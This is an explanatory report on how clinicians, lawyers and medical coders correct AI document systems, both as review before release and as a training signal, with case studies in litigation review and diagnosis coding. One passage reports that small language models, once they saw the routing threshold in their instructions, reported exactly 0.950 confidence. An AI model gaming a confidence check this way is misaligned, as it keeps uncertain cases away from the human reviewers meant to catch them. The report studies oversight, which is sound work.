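# Expert corrections as oversight of AI document systems in medicine and law

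## What expert corrections do in a document system

Hospitals, insurers and law firms use AI systems to write and sort documents. Some listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. Others read a hospital record and propose the standard diagnosis and procedure codes for the bill, or search a company's email for what it must hand over in a lawsuit. All these systems make mistakes, so the organisations that run them ask clinicians, lawyers and medical coders (specialists who turn clinical records into codes) to check the output. The professional makes an expert correction by changing, rejecting or confirming that output. Confirming counts as a correction because clicking "approve" determines what happens to a document just as much as rewriting it does.

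In review before release, an expert's correction can stop an error before anyone signs, files, bills or sends the document. A correction can also be a training signal, meaning that someone uses it, or its absence, to change how the system behaves later. The phrase "human in the loop" covers both uses, which is unhelpful because a system can have either one without the other, and they fail in different ways.

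### One document, from arrival to correction

Tian, Chen and Queiroz (2026), in *HIRA*, describe a production system that sorts trade-finance paperwork into 80 categories. Many of the categories are near-synonyms, such as several kinds of invoice or certificate. The system comes from banking, but banks work under similar constraints to hospitals and law firms, and the paper sets out every step of the loop.

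The system compares a certificate with a store of labelled examples by keywords, meaning and page appearance, and gives each category a share of the total similarity score. If the top category's share is at least 0.675, the system accepts that label without human review. Otherwise, a language model on the organisation's own hardware reads the text alongside the most similar examples and proposes a label with a confidence level. The system accepts this label if at least one of those examples has it and the model's confidence reaches the threshold of 0.95. If not, the certificate goes to a human reviewer.

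The reviewer picks the right category, and the system stores the certificate and its label as a new example. The more wrong the system was, the more the example counts. Its weight is e^(−*m*/0.1), limited to between 0.1 and 10, where *m* is the true category's score share minus that of its strongest rival. A correction where the true category trailed by 0.2 gets a weight of about 7.4, more than fifty times the weight of about 0.14 for a confirmation where it led by 0.2. The system also counts which pairs of categories it confuses and adds words that distinguish them to the language model's next prompt, but the model itself never changes.

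The system sent 1,945 of the 30,233 documents (6.4%) to a person, which took one reviewer about six working days. The result can be judged by recall and precision. For a category such as invoices, recall is the share of all real invoices that the system labels as invoices. Precision is the share of the documents it labels as invoices that really are invoices. The F1 score combines the two into one number between 0 and 1, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all categories, so that a rare category counts as much as a common one.

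Tian and colleagues report that macro-F1 rose from 0.62 for a language model working alone to 0.85 for the full system with corrections. The full system scored 0.79 before any corrections, so the corrections account for roughly six of the 23 points gained. They barely helped the 38 rarest categories, where the score went from 0.695 to 0.701.

### Either job without the other

In the trade-finance system, one action did both jobs for the 6.4% of documents that reached a person. In many other systems, it does only one. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks, and separates it into layers. A radiologist who fixes an AI-generated report for a specific patient is doing real-time oversight. A designer who monitors performance over many cases and eventually retrains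 the system is doing systemic oversight, but the radiologist's fix may never reach that designer.

In the English health service, a supplier's AI model often should not learn from clinicians' corrections. An ambient scribe is a tool that listens to a consultation and drafts the note or letter. Under NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, the user is accountable for accuracy and should check every output before it enters the record. Organisations should also ensure that the supplier does not use patient data for purposes beyond the individual's care, so the supplier's model will not learn from corrections made under those terms.

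When developers train chatbots, by contrast, they pay annotators to compare two responses and mark the better one. The annotator's judgement shapes the model, but it cannot stop an error in a document because no document is waiting for release. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, contrast this with edits that people make because they need the text themselves. Those edits cost nothing extra to collect, and Misra and colleagues assume that they are of reasonable quality because the user has a stake in the result. That assumption is less safe in a hospital, where the patient has the most at stake but usually never sees the draft.

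### How a correction changes the system

Retraining is the heaviest method: developers run the training process again with the corrections in the data. The blog post *Learning from Accountants* (2026), whose author works with the invoice-coding company PredictAP, reports that PredictAP does this daily. Fine-tuning is lighter, a further round of training on top of an existing model. Misra and colleagues set out three ways to fine-tune on an edit:

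- Developers can train the model to produce the edited text.
- They can train it to prefer the edited text to the original draft.
- They can count how many small changes turn the draft into the edited version, and train the model to keep that number low.

In Misra and colleagues' tests with simulated users, a combination of methods did better than any one alone. Drafts that nobody edited remain a problem. An unedited draft has no changes, so it scores as perfect, and the first method copies it as a model answer. The data are the same whether the user read the draft carefully or not at all. Edits also need care, because some add or change content that the model's inputs do not support. *Actionable Feedback* (2026), a study of hospital summaries, separates these ungrounded edits from those the inputs support.

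Other methods don't change the model. The trade-finance system adds examples to its store. *MADP* (Gosmar and Zenezini, 2026) describes an invoice system that turns each correction into new examples and refined instructions in the prompt, then applies them to similar documents already in the queue. People can also write or edit fixed rules, which work the same way every time. For instance, the invoice system checks that subtotal plus tax equals the total.

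The lighter methods are popular in regulated firms partly because they avoid governance reviews. According to Tian and colleagues, retraining a model at a bank triggers a review, with new tests and sign-off from risk and legal staff, that can take weeks even for a minor update. Adding an example to a store requires no such review, so a reviewer's mistake can start to influence other documents before anyone checks it. Tian and colleagues therefore cap the weight of each example, so that one confidently wrong correction cannot dominate, and gradually reduce the influence of old examples. *Learning from Accountants* describes the same tension in terms of learning speed. A system that learns too fast picks up the reviewer's slips, while one that learns too slowly makes people fix the same error repeatedly.

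### Arrangements for checking

Organisations mostly choose among five designs, and they can combine them.

- Review of every output. An expert checks each document before release, as NHS England asks of clinicians who use ambient scribes. The cost grows with every document.
- Routing by confidence threshold. Experts see only the cases that score below a cut-off. Gosmar and Zenezini typically set it between 80% and 90%, depending on such things as the type of document and how reliable the supplier is. Google Cloud's *Human-in-the-Loop Overview* describes the same filter for its document service.
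- Review of a random sample. Experts check a fixed percentage whatever the score. *AI Assurance* (2026) recommends this alongside thresholds, to catch kinds of failure that the automated scores do not cover. If the experts' judgements stay out of training, the sample can also serve as a validation sample, used to estimate error rates. AWS built both sampling and threshold routing into its Augmented AI service, which it closed to new customers on 30 July 2026, according to AWS's *Using Amazon Augmented AI for Human Review*.
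- Second review by a senior expert. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses that front-line colleagues made with an AI tool.
- Monitoring after release. Staff audit finished documents, read incident reports and watch for a slow loss of accuracy. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells organisations to collect and analyse this data independently of the manufacturer.

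Threshold routing saves the most expert time per document, but it depends entirely on the score. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics, using eight reasonable set-ups that differed in details such as the prompt and the output format. Accuracy varied only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but a threshold of 0.99 sent 0.9% of outputs to a human under one set-up and 41.0% under another. Some of this difference may come from how Yorke extracted the score, since a model that writes out its reasoning first may get its score before it reaches the answer. But an organisation that buys such a system inherits these choices, often without knowing it. Tian and colleagues met a cruder version of this problem when small language models that could see the threshold in their instructions simply reported 0.950 as their confidence. They fixed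 it by making the models choose from a short ordered list of levels.

Asking several models and trusting them when they agree does not solve the problem either. In Yorke's experiment, all eight set-ups gave the same label on 191 questions where the human coders gave a different one.

### The expert as a source of error

All five designs depend on the expert noticing errors. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes this less likely. Sánchez (2026) reviewed studies of doctors who use diagnostic AI in *Augmentation or erosion?* and found, in small or otherwise limited experiments, that readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Interface design can reduce or worsen the bias. Gosmar and Zenezini's invoice screen lets reviewers confirm high-scoring documents quickly without going through the fields, so a confirmation there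 is weak evidence that anyone checked the amounts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists countermeasures, including making reviewers commit to their own judgement before they see the machine's and auditing a sample of their agreements for rubber-stamping. *READY or Not* (2026) goes further and treats the reviewers' success rate as a number to measure, or at least to declare as an assumption. This seems clearly right, because a reviewer is a kind of classifier, and a classifier's recall should be known before it is deployed.

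Careful experts also disagree with each other. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 29,511 cases in which two or more physicians judged whether an AI answer to a health question met a given criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of them. The identity of the physician accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so a few unusually strict doctors do not explain the disagreement. Physicians agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers and disagreed on borderline ones. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference, which suggests that giving reviewers fuller information would help somewhat.

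Diagnosis codes show a similar pattern. In *Automated vs. manual coding of neuroimaging reports via natural language processing*, agreement between human reviewers fell from 0.51–0.63 for three-character codes to 0.39–0.55 for the more specific seven-character codes, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. So a stored correction is sometimes only one expert's opinion, but its database entry looks the same as one that records a fact about the document.

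### Why regulated work is different

An error in a clinical note can lead to the wrong treatment, and an error in a lawsuit can give away a client's secrets or break a court's rules. The law also makes a person responsible for the document. eCFR's *42 CFR 482.24* requires American hospitals to have the person responsible for each entry in a patient's record authenticate it. In American civil litigation, *Rule 26. Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery* requires a lawyer to sign each response to a discovery request (a demand for evidence from the other side) in the lawyer's own name, certifying that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry. Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) reports that English clinicians keep full responsibility for the accuracy of their records when an AI scribe drafts them.

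A signature shows who is responsible for a mistake but doesn't make the mistake easier to see. A signed document also looks verified to whoever trains the next version of the system, whether or not anyone checked it.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a hospital's AI scribe drafts 1,000 clinic letters, 50 of which contain a serious error. Clinicians review all 1,000 and catch 30 of the 50, so their recall is 60%. They change none of the letters that were fine, so the precision of their corrections is 100%. If they had also needlessly changed 10 of those letters, precision would be 30 out of 40, or 75%.

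As review before release, this is a clear gain. Without the clinicians, 50 dangerous letters go out, and with them 20 do.

The same work looks worse as a training signal. The hospital stores 30 corrected letters and 970 approved ones as correct examples, but 20 of the approved ones are wrong. Those 20 are only about 2% of the stored letters, but they are 40% of the 50 letters in which the model made a mistake. Training on the 30 corrected letters teaches the model the right answer, while training on the other 20 reinforces the mistake. The 20 are probably not a random sample of the 50, because reviewers tend to miss errors that read well. If most of the 20 leave out a drug that the patient takes, approvals of that error may outnumber corrections, and retraining can entrench it, a process known as error amplification.

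The hospital's log records only the errors that clinicians catch. It contains 30 corrections in 1,000 letters, so the error rate appears to be 3% when it is actually 5%. If the clinicians get busier next month and catch only 15 of 50 errors, the apparent rate will fall to 1.5%, and somebody may well report that the system has improved.

A second expert could estimate how many errors the first missed by checking a random sample of 200 of the 970 approved letters against recordings of the consultations. The check should find about 4 serious errors, which scales to roughly 20 across all 970 letters. Adding the 30 errors already caught gives an estimated total of 50 errors and a recall of 60%. The estimate is rough, since a sample of that size could easily contain anywhere from 1 to 8 errors, and a second expert who tends to miss the same errors as the first will find fewer. The check is also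 possible only if the hospital keeps recordings. NHS England's guidance allows organisations to delete them once a professional has signed off the summary, unless they need them to monitor the tool's accuracy.

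## Lawyers training document search in litigation

A responsive document is one that a party in a lawsuit must hand over because the other side's discovery request covers it. A large company may have to find its responsive documents among hundreds of thousands of emails and chat messages. In *10 Things New Lawyers Should Know About Technology-Assisted Review*, Guruli (2026) calls document review the most expensive part of discovery.

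Technology-assisted review reduces how much lawyers have to read. They mark some documents as responsive or non-responsive, and a classifier (software that sorts items into categories) learns from those marks and scores or ranks the rest. A single mark can determine whether a document is given to the other side, and it also changes the scores of thousands of others.

### Three ways to train the classifier

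In July 2026 the two sides in an antitrust case against the healthcare company Zelis and several insurers filed a *Joint Progress Report* (2026) with an agreed protocol for technology-assisted review. It sets out one-off training, often called TAR 1.0, in unusual detail:

1. A senior lawyer who knows the case marks 2,000 random documents. This control set stays out of training and serves as a benchmark.
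2. Lawyers mark at least 1,750 other random documents, called the seed set, and the classifier learns from them.
3. Senior lawyers mark further batches, some random and some picked by judgement. After each round, the team compares the classifier's predictions with the control set.
4. Training ends when recall reaches 70% with precision of at least 60%. The team then applies the finished classifier to the whole collection, with a cut-off score that separates likely responsive documents from the rest.

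In continuous active learning, or TAR 2.0, the classifier keeps training throughout the review. Active learning means the system chooses which items an expert labels next. Here it puts the highest-scoring unread documents first, a reviewer marks each as relevant or not, and the classifier retrains and re-ranks the rest. Reviewers stop when they find few new relevant documents. By then they have read every document they hand over, but no one has read the lowest-ranked documents.

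That becomes expensive when there are many responsive documents, since someone has to read them all. Scalable continuous active learning (S-CAL) fixes the amount of reading in advance. Lawyers mark only a sample of, say, 2,000 documents, which the software draws with known probabilities as the ranking develops. The classifier then scores the whole collection. The known probabilities also let the software estimate how many responsive documents exist and the recall and precision at each possible cut-off.

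Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, rejected lawyers' long-held assumption that reading every document was the most reliable method, after testing it on data from a public research exercise. In 2014 they compared three training methods on eight review tasks. According to the summary in *QuOTeS* (2023), reviewers had the least to read when a keyword search supplied the first training documents and a fixed rule, rather than random selection, picked the later ones.

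Courts quickly accepted technology-assisted review. Judge Andrew Peck gave it the first formal approval in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012). By 2015, a New York federal court had called it "black letter law" that a party may use the technique on its own documents.

### When to stop, and how to check

In a continuous review, responsive documents are common early on and then become rarer. Under the Zelis protocol, a party can stop only when the last three or four batches, totaling at least 1,000 documents, contain no more than 10–15% responsive ones. A low percentage may mean that few responsive documents remain, or that the classifier was never trained on an example of the kind that remains.

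Lawyers test the search results on a validation sample. Guruli describes the common method, an elusion test, in which they read a random sample of the documents that the model classed as irrelevant. The share that turns out to be responsive is the elusion rate. The test misses responsive documents that a reviewer read and wrongly marked non-responsive. The validation sample in the Zelis protocol covers these errors by including 400 documents that the review accepted and another 400 that human reviewers rejected.

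Leaving out the sample of rejected documents can inflate the recall estimate, as an invented example shows. A review accepts 20,000 documents, reviewers read and reject 30,000, and nobody reads another 150,000. A senior lawyer samples all three piles and finds that 95%, 5% and 1% are responsive. Those rates imply 19,000, 1,500 and 1,500 responsive documents, so recall is 19,000 out of 22,000, or 86%. Without the sample of rejected documents, the estimate would be 19,000 out of 20,500, or 93%.

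*The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) blames vendors and commentators for spreading the idea that the software needs validation but keyword searches and manual review do not. It also objects to how lawyers choose sample sizes. They usually pick a margin of error *m* and read about 0.96/*m*² documents, which gives 95% confidence. A margin of five percentage points takes 385 documents, and a margin of two takes 2,401. But that margin applies to the estimated share of all documents that are responsive. The estimate of recall depends only on the responsive documents in the sample, which may be very few.

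### The Redgrave study

In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a comparison of this older kind of review with a generative AI tool. Robert Keeling, who led the study, summarises it in a post on the tool maker's blog (Keeling, in *Results Are In*). The test used 45,004 documents from a public archive of opioid industry records. The standard was deliberately hard, since a responsive document had to contain evidence of compliance with, violation of or reckless disregard of federal requirements, and a mention of opioid sales was not enough.

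For the older method, 24 first-pass reviewers used Relativity Active Learning, which ranked the documents as they worked. They marked 34,409 documents in ranked order and later the remaining 10,595, so every document had a human label. Cimplifi's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) adds that the reviewers, whom Cimplifi supplied, did not know they were part of a study. For the newer method, a lawyer wrote instructions for Relativity aiR for Review, a tool built on a large language model, and aiR labelled every document.

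A senior expert then judged a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either set of results, and found 73 responsive. The active-learning review had identified 47 of them and aiR 64.

| | Active learning with reviewers | aiR |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 47/73 = 64.4% | 64/73 = 87.7% |
| 95% confidence interval for recall | 52.3%–75.3% | 77.9%–94.2% |
| Precision | 39.2% | 28.6% |
| Elusion | 3% | 1% |
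| Lawyers' time | about 1,123 hours | about 18 hours |

The intervals are wide because recall is estimated from 73 documents rather than the full sample of 1,000. For 47 out of 73, the standard error is the square root of 0.644 × 0.356 / 73, or about 5.6 percentage points. Two standard errors give a margin of about plus or minus 11 points, compared with about three if the estimate used 1,000 documents. Despite their width, the two intervals do not overlap, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap.

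Keeling argues that the result favours aiR on more than speed. A single missed document can change a case, so retrieving more documents may be worth the extra reading. He attributes the low precision of both methods partly to the rarity of responsive documents in the collection. He does not present the study as a benchmark for every case.

The most troubling result is that the older review passed a court-accepted quality check, used correctly, despite missing more than a third of the relevant documents. Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, points out that when the team took a standard sample of the documents it had set aside, the check gave a recall of 100%. A random sample of the whole collection gave 64%.

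### Why the two recall figures are not comparable

*Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, October 2026) reanalysed Redgrave's data and gave three reasons not to compare 88% with 64%.

The main reason is that the methods had different final steps. In the active-learning review, a document counted as found only if the software ranked it high enough for someone to read and a first-pass reviewer then marked it responsive. With aiR, the tool's label was enough. Cormack and Grossman therefore calculated recall for both tools under both rules:

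| | Tool's selection is final | First-pass reviewers have the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Relativity Active Learning | 97.2% | 64% |
| aiR | 88% | 59.5% |

Redgrave's headline compares the bottom left of this table with the top right. Within either column, aiR has no advantage.

The table also shows that the reviewers rejected most of the missing documents. A recall of 97.2% means that the ranking put about 71 of the 73 responsive documents in front of them. They approved 47, so they must have read and rejected about 24. The elusion test searched the unread documents, which contained only the two or so that the ranking had missed.

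They also object that the first-pass reviewers, the lawyer who wrote aiR's instructions and the senior expert each understood "responsive" somewhat differently, so the scores partly measure whose understanding happened to match the expert's. Their other objection is that the two methods struck different balances between recall and precision. Whether finding ten more responsive documents justifies reading or handing over a hundred more irrelevant ones depends on the case.

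Cormack and Grossman compare the methods at every possible cut-off, find that the differences fall within the sampling error, and conclude that the methods are comparable. The older software's 97.2% in the table does not show that it is better, because the figure comes from a reading list that covered 76% of the collection, and a random 76% would have contained about 56 of the 73. aiR flagged only about 22% of the sample. Cormack and Grossman accept that handing over the whole reading list would probably be disproportionate.

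Redgrave's comparison still measures what each workflow delivered. But Keeling also says people could review the extra documents that aiR flags. If this same team had done that review, recall would have dropped from 88% to 59.5%. The benefit depends on having better reviewers than this team or leaving the tool's decisions unchanged.

Cormack and Grossman developed continuous active learning and S-CAL, so they have a stake in the outcome, as does Keeling, who was writing on the blog of aiR's maker. Cormack and Grossman report that S-CAL, trained on 2,000 of the first-pass reviewers' labels, substantially matched aiR. At the team's pace, labelling 2,000 documents would take roughly 50 to 65 hours. That is far less than 1,123 hours but about three times what aiR needed, so a weaker form of Redgrave's claim about lawyers' time still holds. Nobody can compare total cost, because Relativity declined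 to tell Cormack and Grossman how much AI use a subscription includes or what it charges for more.

They have the stronger argument on precision. As Keeling implies, a given classifier becomes less precise as responsive documents get rarer. But in the data behind the 2011 study, precision still ranged from 67% to 88%, even though only 0.3% to 1.5% of the emails were responsive to a given request, compared with about 7% in Redgrave's collection.

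### How much legal reviewers disagree

Cormack and Grossman measure disagreement by overlap, the number of documents that both reviewers call responsive divided by the number that at least one does. The first-pass team rejected 34% of the 73 documents the expert called responsive, so both accepted 48. The expert rejected 61% of the documents the team accepted, so the team must have accepted about 124 in the sample. At least one side accepted 73 + 124 − 48 = 149 documents, so the overlap is 48/149, or 0.322.

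An overlap below one-third is fairly normal and doesn't necessarily mean the team is bad. Earlier studies that Cormack and Grossman cite found overlaps of 0.158 to 0.350 between professional reviewers. When one archivist judged the same documents twice, the overlap was 0.602 to 0.806, so even a system that perfectly copied an expert's first judgments would not fully match the second.

After the blind review, Redgrave's expert looked again at 151 documents that aiR had flagged and the expert had rejected, this time with aiR's reasons and citations on screen. The expert changed ten of them to responsive, which Keeling presents as human and machine working well together. Cameron adds that the expert moved six more to "borderline", but concludes that if the ten changes were right, the expert had originally found only 73 of at least 83 responsive documents, or 88%, about the same recall as the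 tool under test.

If the changes were wrong, the expert gave up correct answers because of fluent explanations, which would be automation bias. No second expert judged the changes, so the study doesn't establish whether they were right. It also tested only one direction, since nobody showed the expert arguments against marking the other 73 documents responsive, as they already were.

### Learning from imperfect reviewers

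S-CAL learned from labels by the same reviewers who had rejected a third of the documents the expert had marked responsive, but it agreed with the expert more closely than they did. At the cut-off where S-CAL's estimates of its recall and precision were equal, its overlap with the expert was 0.361, compared with 0.322 for the reviewers.

Averaging could explain this. A tired reviewer may mislabel one email and then label four similar ones correctly, and a classifier that looks for general patterns will mostly follow the four. If each label has a 30% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the majority of five labels will be wrong only about 16% of the time. Averaging doesn't help when all five labels come from the same misunderstanding of the request, because then they are all wrong.

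The finding is fragile. In this one lawsuit, if the model flagged as many documents as the team did, an overlap of 0.361 would mean about 52 documents in common with the expert instead of 48. Overlap also depends heavily on the cut-off. aiR scored 0.275 when Cormack and Grossman counted marginal documents as responsive and 0.421 when they did not, a much larger difference than the one between S-CAL and its trainers. Cormack and Grossman say the result fits earlier work, but on this evidence it is safer to say that S-CAL did no worse than its trainers than to say it did better.

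The ranking offers firmer support. Cameron reasonably worries that a reviewer's mistake goes back into the system as training data. The damage was limited here: the active-learning software trained on the team's mistakes throughout and still showed the team about 71 of the 73 responsive documents. The labels worked tolerably well as a training signal and badly as a final decision. This was nearly the reverse of the earlier hospital example, where the clinicians' review prevented harm but their approvals taught the model errors.

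The classifier's rankings can therefore help the parties find mistakes in the labels used to train it. The Zelis protocol requires the parties to look regularly at documents that reviewers marked responsive but the software ranked low, and at those marked not responsive but ranked high. When they find a wrong label, they correct it and feed the correction back into training.

Shared errors are harder to catch, and litigation gives people a motive to make them. *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (2015) notes that the adversarial setting may give a reviewer little incentive to search as well as possible. A company's reviewers may read a request narrowly, in good faith or not, and a classifier they train will reproduce that reading. If the same reviewers judge the validation sample, measured recall will be excellent despite the relevant documents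 their reading excludes.

Judge Thomas Hixson confronted this problem in *Federal Trade Commission v. Uber* on 2 July 2026. According to eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026), Uber's reviewers were marking about 10% of documents as responsive. Uber attributed this to broad search terms, while the FTC suspected the reviewers were too strict. Hixson saw no way to settle the dispute without data, so he ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of 300 documents that reviewers had marked non-responsive in its initial seed set, excluding legally privileged ones. If the reviewers had trained the model wrongly, he could order Uber to retrain it.

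A sample of that size could expose a serious problem. If 5% of the rejected documents were responsive, the FTC would expect to find about 15 among the 300. Since reviewers had rejected nine documents for every one they accepted, they would be missing about 31% of all responsive documents. The FTC also wanted Uber's recall target raised from 75% to 85%, but Hixson refused because the production deadline was 11 days away. The sample was probably the more valuable request, because a higher recall target does little good if reviewers measure recall using a mistaken idea of what is responsive.

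### From labels to prompts

Generative tools such as aiR do not need a seed set. With aiR, lawyers describe the review criteria in ordinary language, and the tool returns a recommendation for each document with a rationale and citations to the text. Lawyers have always written a review protocol, up to dozens of pages long, that tells human reviewers what counts as responsive. *Beyond the Bar* compares this protocol to a prompt, the written instructions for a language model, and asks whether it could guide the software directly. Relativity recommends testing aiR prompts on documents that humans have reviewed, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*.

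The lawyer therefore corrects the tool by rewriting its instructions when it gets a test document wrong, then running them again. A lawyer can read a prompt and see what rule it contains, which nobody can do with 2,000 labels, and can fix a known misreading in one sentence. But one wrong label among 2,000 has little influence because the correct labels offset it, whereas a prompt that defines "compliance" too narrowly applies that mistake to the whole collection.

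Lawyers also have less control over the cut-off with aiR because it sorts documents into a few categories, whereas a ranking lets them stop at any point. Cormack and Grossman found only two workable cut-offs in Redgrave's data and no principled way to choose between them.

Success in one case does not predict much about the next, so each new case and prompt needs its own validation sample. *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, an earlier study by Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, tested aiR on 1,600 documents from a client's past case. Recall was 89%, almost the same as in the opioid study, but precision was 85%, compared with 29% in that study. The tool was less consistent at sorting documents by legal issue.

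Lower prices will push firms towards using generative AI for document review. In the *Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey* (Robinson, 2026), 23 respondents priced review both by generative AI and by on-site lawyers, and 18 of them put generative AI in a lower price band per document.

### What the other side can see

The party that runs a review holds all the evidence about how well it worked. According to EDRM's *Court Holds That an ESI Protocol Must be Specific*, a California federal court wrote in *Andersen v. Stability AI* (March 2025) that a discovery protocol should "meaningfully address validation procedures". Decisions and agreements from the summer of 2026 show that much depends on what the parties negotiate.

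LinkedIn disclosed in *Schulte v. LinkedIn* that aiR would make the final decisions on which of 204,444 documents were responsive, with lawyers checking samples from each category. The plaintiffs did not object to this, but they asked for the elusion estimates, error rates and number of human reviewers. Judge Laurel Beeler denied the request on 30 June. The parties' existing order required them only to disclose that they were using technology-assisted review, and Beeler treated aiR as a form of it. To get more information, the plaintiffs had to identify a specific deficiency in what LinkedIn had produced.

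Peck, the judge who approved the older technology in 2012 and now a lawyer at DLA Piper, describes this as the first federal decision to accept generative AI in that role. DLA Piper (2026) emphasises that the court judged the new tool by the same standard of reasonableness as the old one. The ruling does not bind other courts. ComplexDiscovery notes that it also leaves the plaintiffs in an awkward position, because only LinkedIn has the data needed to measure elusion. That data would reveal a gap in the production, but the plaintiffs must find a gap before they can see the data.

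English law has gone less far. In *Gormsen v. Meta* (December 2025), the Competition Appeal Tribunal declined to require or forbid AI-assisted review, and said the technology was acceptable where it assists human review under rigorous checks.

A week after *Schulte*, a different judge in the same California district approved an agreement in *James v. Cerebras* that contained nearly everything Beeler had declined to order. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) sets out the terms. Each party must disclose its prompts and show any later change within three business days. Each must also sample the documents that the AI excluded, at 95% confidence with a two-point margin of error, and the parties expect elusion of no more than 3%. ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) concludes that a party who wants this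 information should bargain for it at the start.

A review can meet the 3% limit and still miss many responsive documents. In Redgrave's sample, the active-learning review selected about 120 documents and left 880, of which 26 were responsive. Its elusion rate of 2.95% would pass, even though it missed 36% of the responsive documents. If only 3% of a collection were responsive, a party could hand over nothing and still meet the limit. A minimum for recall, like the 70% in the Zelis protocol, does not have this flaw.

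Courts have not settled whether a party can demand the prompts when nobody has agreed to share them. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) advises lawyers to treat prompts as work product, meaning material prepared for litigation that the other side generally cannot see. It regards as equally unsettled whether courts might order disclosure of the tool's written rationales. Uber argued that its training documents were work product and lost. Hixson pointed out that by the same logic the responsive documents would be protected too, and no review would ever produce anything. That reasoning is harder to apply to a prompt, which contains the lawyer's own analysis of the case. A judge also could not have ordered LinkedIn to hand over rejected seed documents, because LinkedIn had no seed set. The closest substitute would be a random sample of the documents that aiR rejected,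 which the plaintiffs could read without seeing the prompt.

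## Medical coders correcting suggested diagnosis codes

When a patient leaves an American hospital, a medical coder reads the discharge summary and the rest of the record, and translates the diagnoses into codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). The coder has to choose several codes for each patient from a list of tens of thousands, whereas a lawyer in a document review mostly makes yes-or-no decisions. Gan, Rybinski and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aligning AI Research with the Needs of Clinical Coding Workflows* that the codes place the stay in a payment group with its own rate, so a coding error can make the bill wrong.

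The American version, ICD-10-CM, has over 70,000 diagnosis codes. *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (Yock, Cao and colleagues, 2026) sets out the steps for choosing one. The coder finds the condition in an alphabetical index, checks the code's rules in a second list, applies the conventions of the code's chapter, and leaves out conditions that did not affect the patient's care. A broken bone needs an injury code, often with an extra character for the stage of treatment, plus separate codes for what caused the injury and where it happened.

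The order of the codes also matters, because the primary diagnosis comes first and usually affects the payment most. Taiwan's rules define it as the reason for admission, but if the hospital treated several diseases, a coder may put any of them first, according to *Application of Clinical Department–Specific AI-Assisted Coding Using Taiwan Diagnosis-Related Groups* (2025). That study compared an early AI tool with a professional coder on 2,632 discharge records. The tool's codes completely matched the coder's in only 11% to 20% of records, depending on the month.

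People find coding hard too. Gan and colleagues cite a review of 32 British studies in which coders' median accuracy was 83%, ranging from 50% to 98%. Coding is difficult partly because most codes are rare. In MIMIC-III, a public set of American hospital records, the 50 most common codes made up about a third of all codes assigned, but no hospital stay had all its codes among those 50. Even the top 800 included every code for only a fifth of stays. Many researchers nevertheless test their systems on the top 50 alone.

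### How CliniCoCo learns from coders

*Optimising the paradigms of human AI collaborative clinical coding* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes CliniCoCo, a system built from about 25,000 records at two Chinese hospitals. The system uses coders' knowledge when people label the data, when the model trains, and when coders work with the finished tool.

Doctors in these hospitals write a short list of diseases on each record, next to long free-text notes. The list may use informal names, be too vague or omit a diagnosis. CliniCoCo automatically matches each name to the closest official one, which produces a large set of labels with many errors. Coders then label a much smaller set properly. The system identifies which codes this smaller set still lacks and sends the coders more records that seem to contain them. Compared with choosing most of the records at random, this form of active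 learning barely changed F1 for the largest groups of diseases but raised it by one to three points for the smaller ones.

Training has three steps. The model starts with records that have no disease list. It then uses the less accurate labels only to learn which records resemble each other. For each pair of records in a batch, the system counts the codes they share and turns the counts into weights. If a record shares three codes with a second record, one with a third and none with the rest, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and training pulls it more strongly towards the second. Gao and colleagues reason that a label can often show that two patients are alike even if the exact code is wrong. The model learns directly which text goes with which code only in the last step, using the coders' clean labels.

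The clean labels also affect each prediction directly. The system finds the three most similar records that coders have labelled and blends their codes with the model's own score:

final score = 0.3 × (score from similar records) + 0.7 × (model's score)

Suppose the model gives a code a score of 0.4, and two of three equally similar records have that code. The final score is 0.3 × 0.67 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 0.48. A wrong label in the clean set would raise or lower scores in the same way, as it would in the trade-finance system's store of examples.

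In the finished tool, coders use a slider to set the confidence threshold for showing a suggestion. Lowering the threshold shows more codes, which raises recall and lowers precision. The tool also highlights the words behind each suggestion and shows similar past cases with their codes.

Gao and colleagues tested how well this works with bad data. They had experts label the records, then introduced errors into 30% of the disease entries by making them vaguer, swapping them for another disease or deleting them. They based the 30% on a 2020 government survey that found diagnosis coding in Chinese hospitals was only about 67% accurate. A quarter of the labelled data kept the experts' labels, which stood in for coders' corrections.

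On sets of 50 or 100 common codes, CliniCoCo's F1 was 0.80 to 0.84. Without the flawed labels, it fell to between 0.67 and 0.71, so flawed data can be very useful if training accounts for its errors. In a separate test on 50 codes, 1,500 expert-labelled records gave an F1 of 0.83, and another 1,500 added only 0.014. A Chinese coder handles about 300 records a month, so labelling the extra records would take one person about five months.

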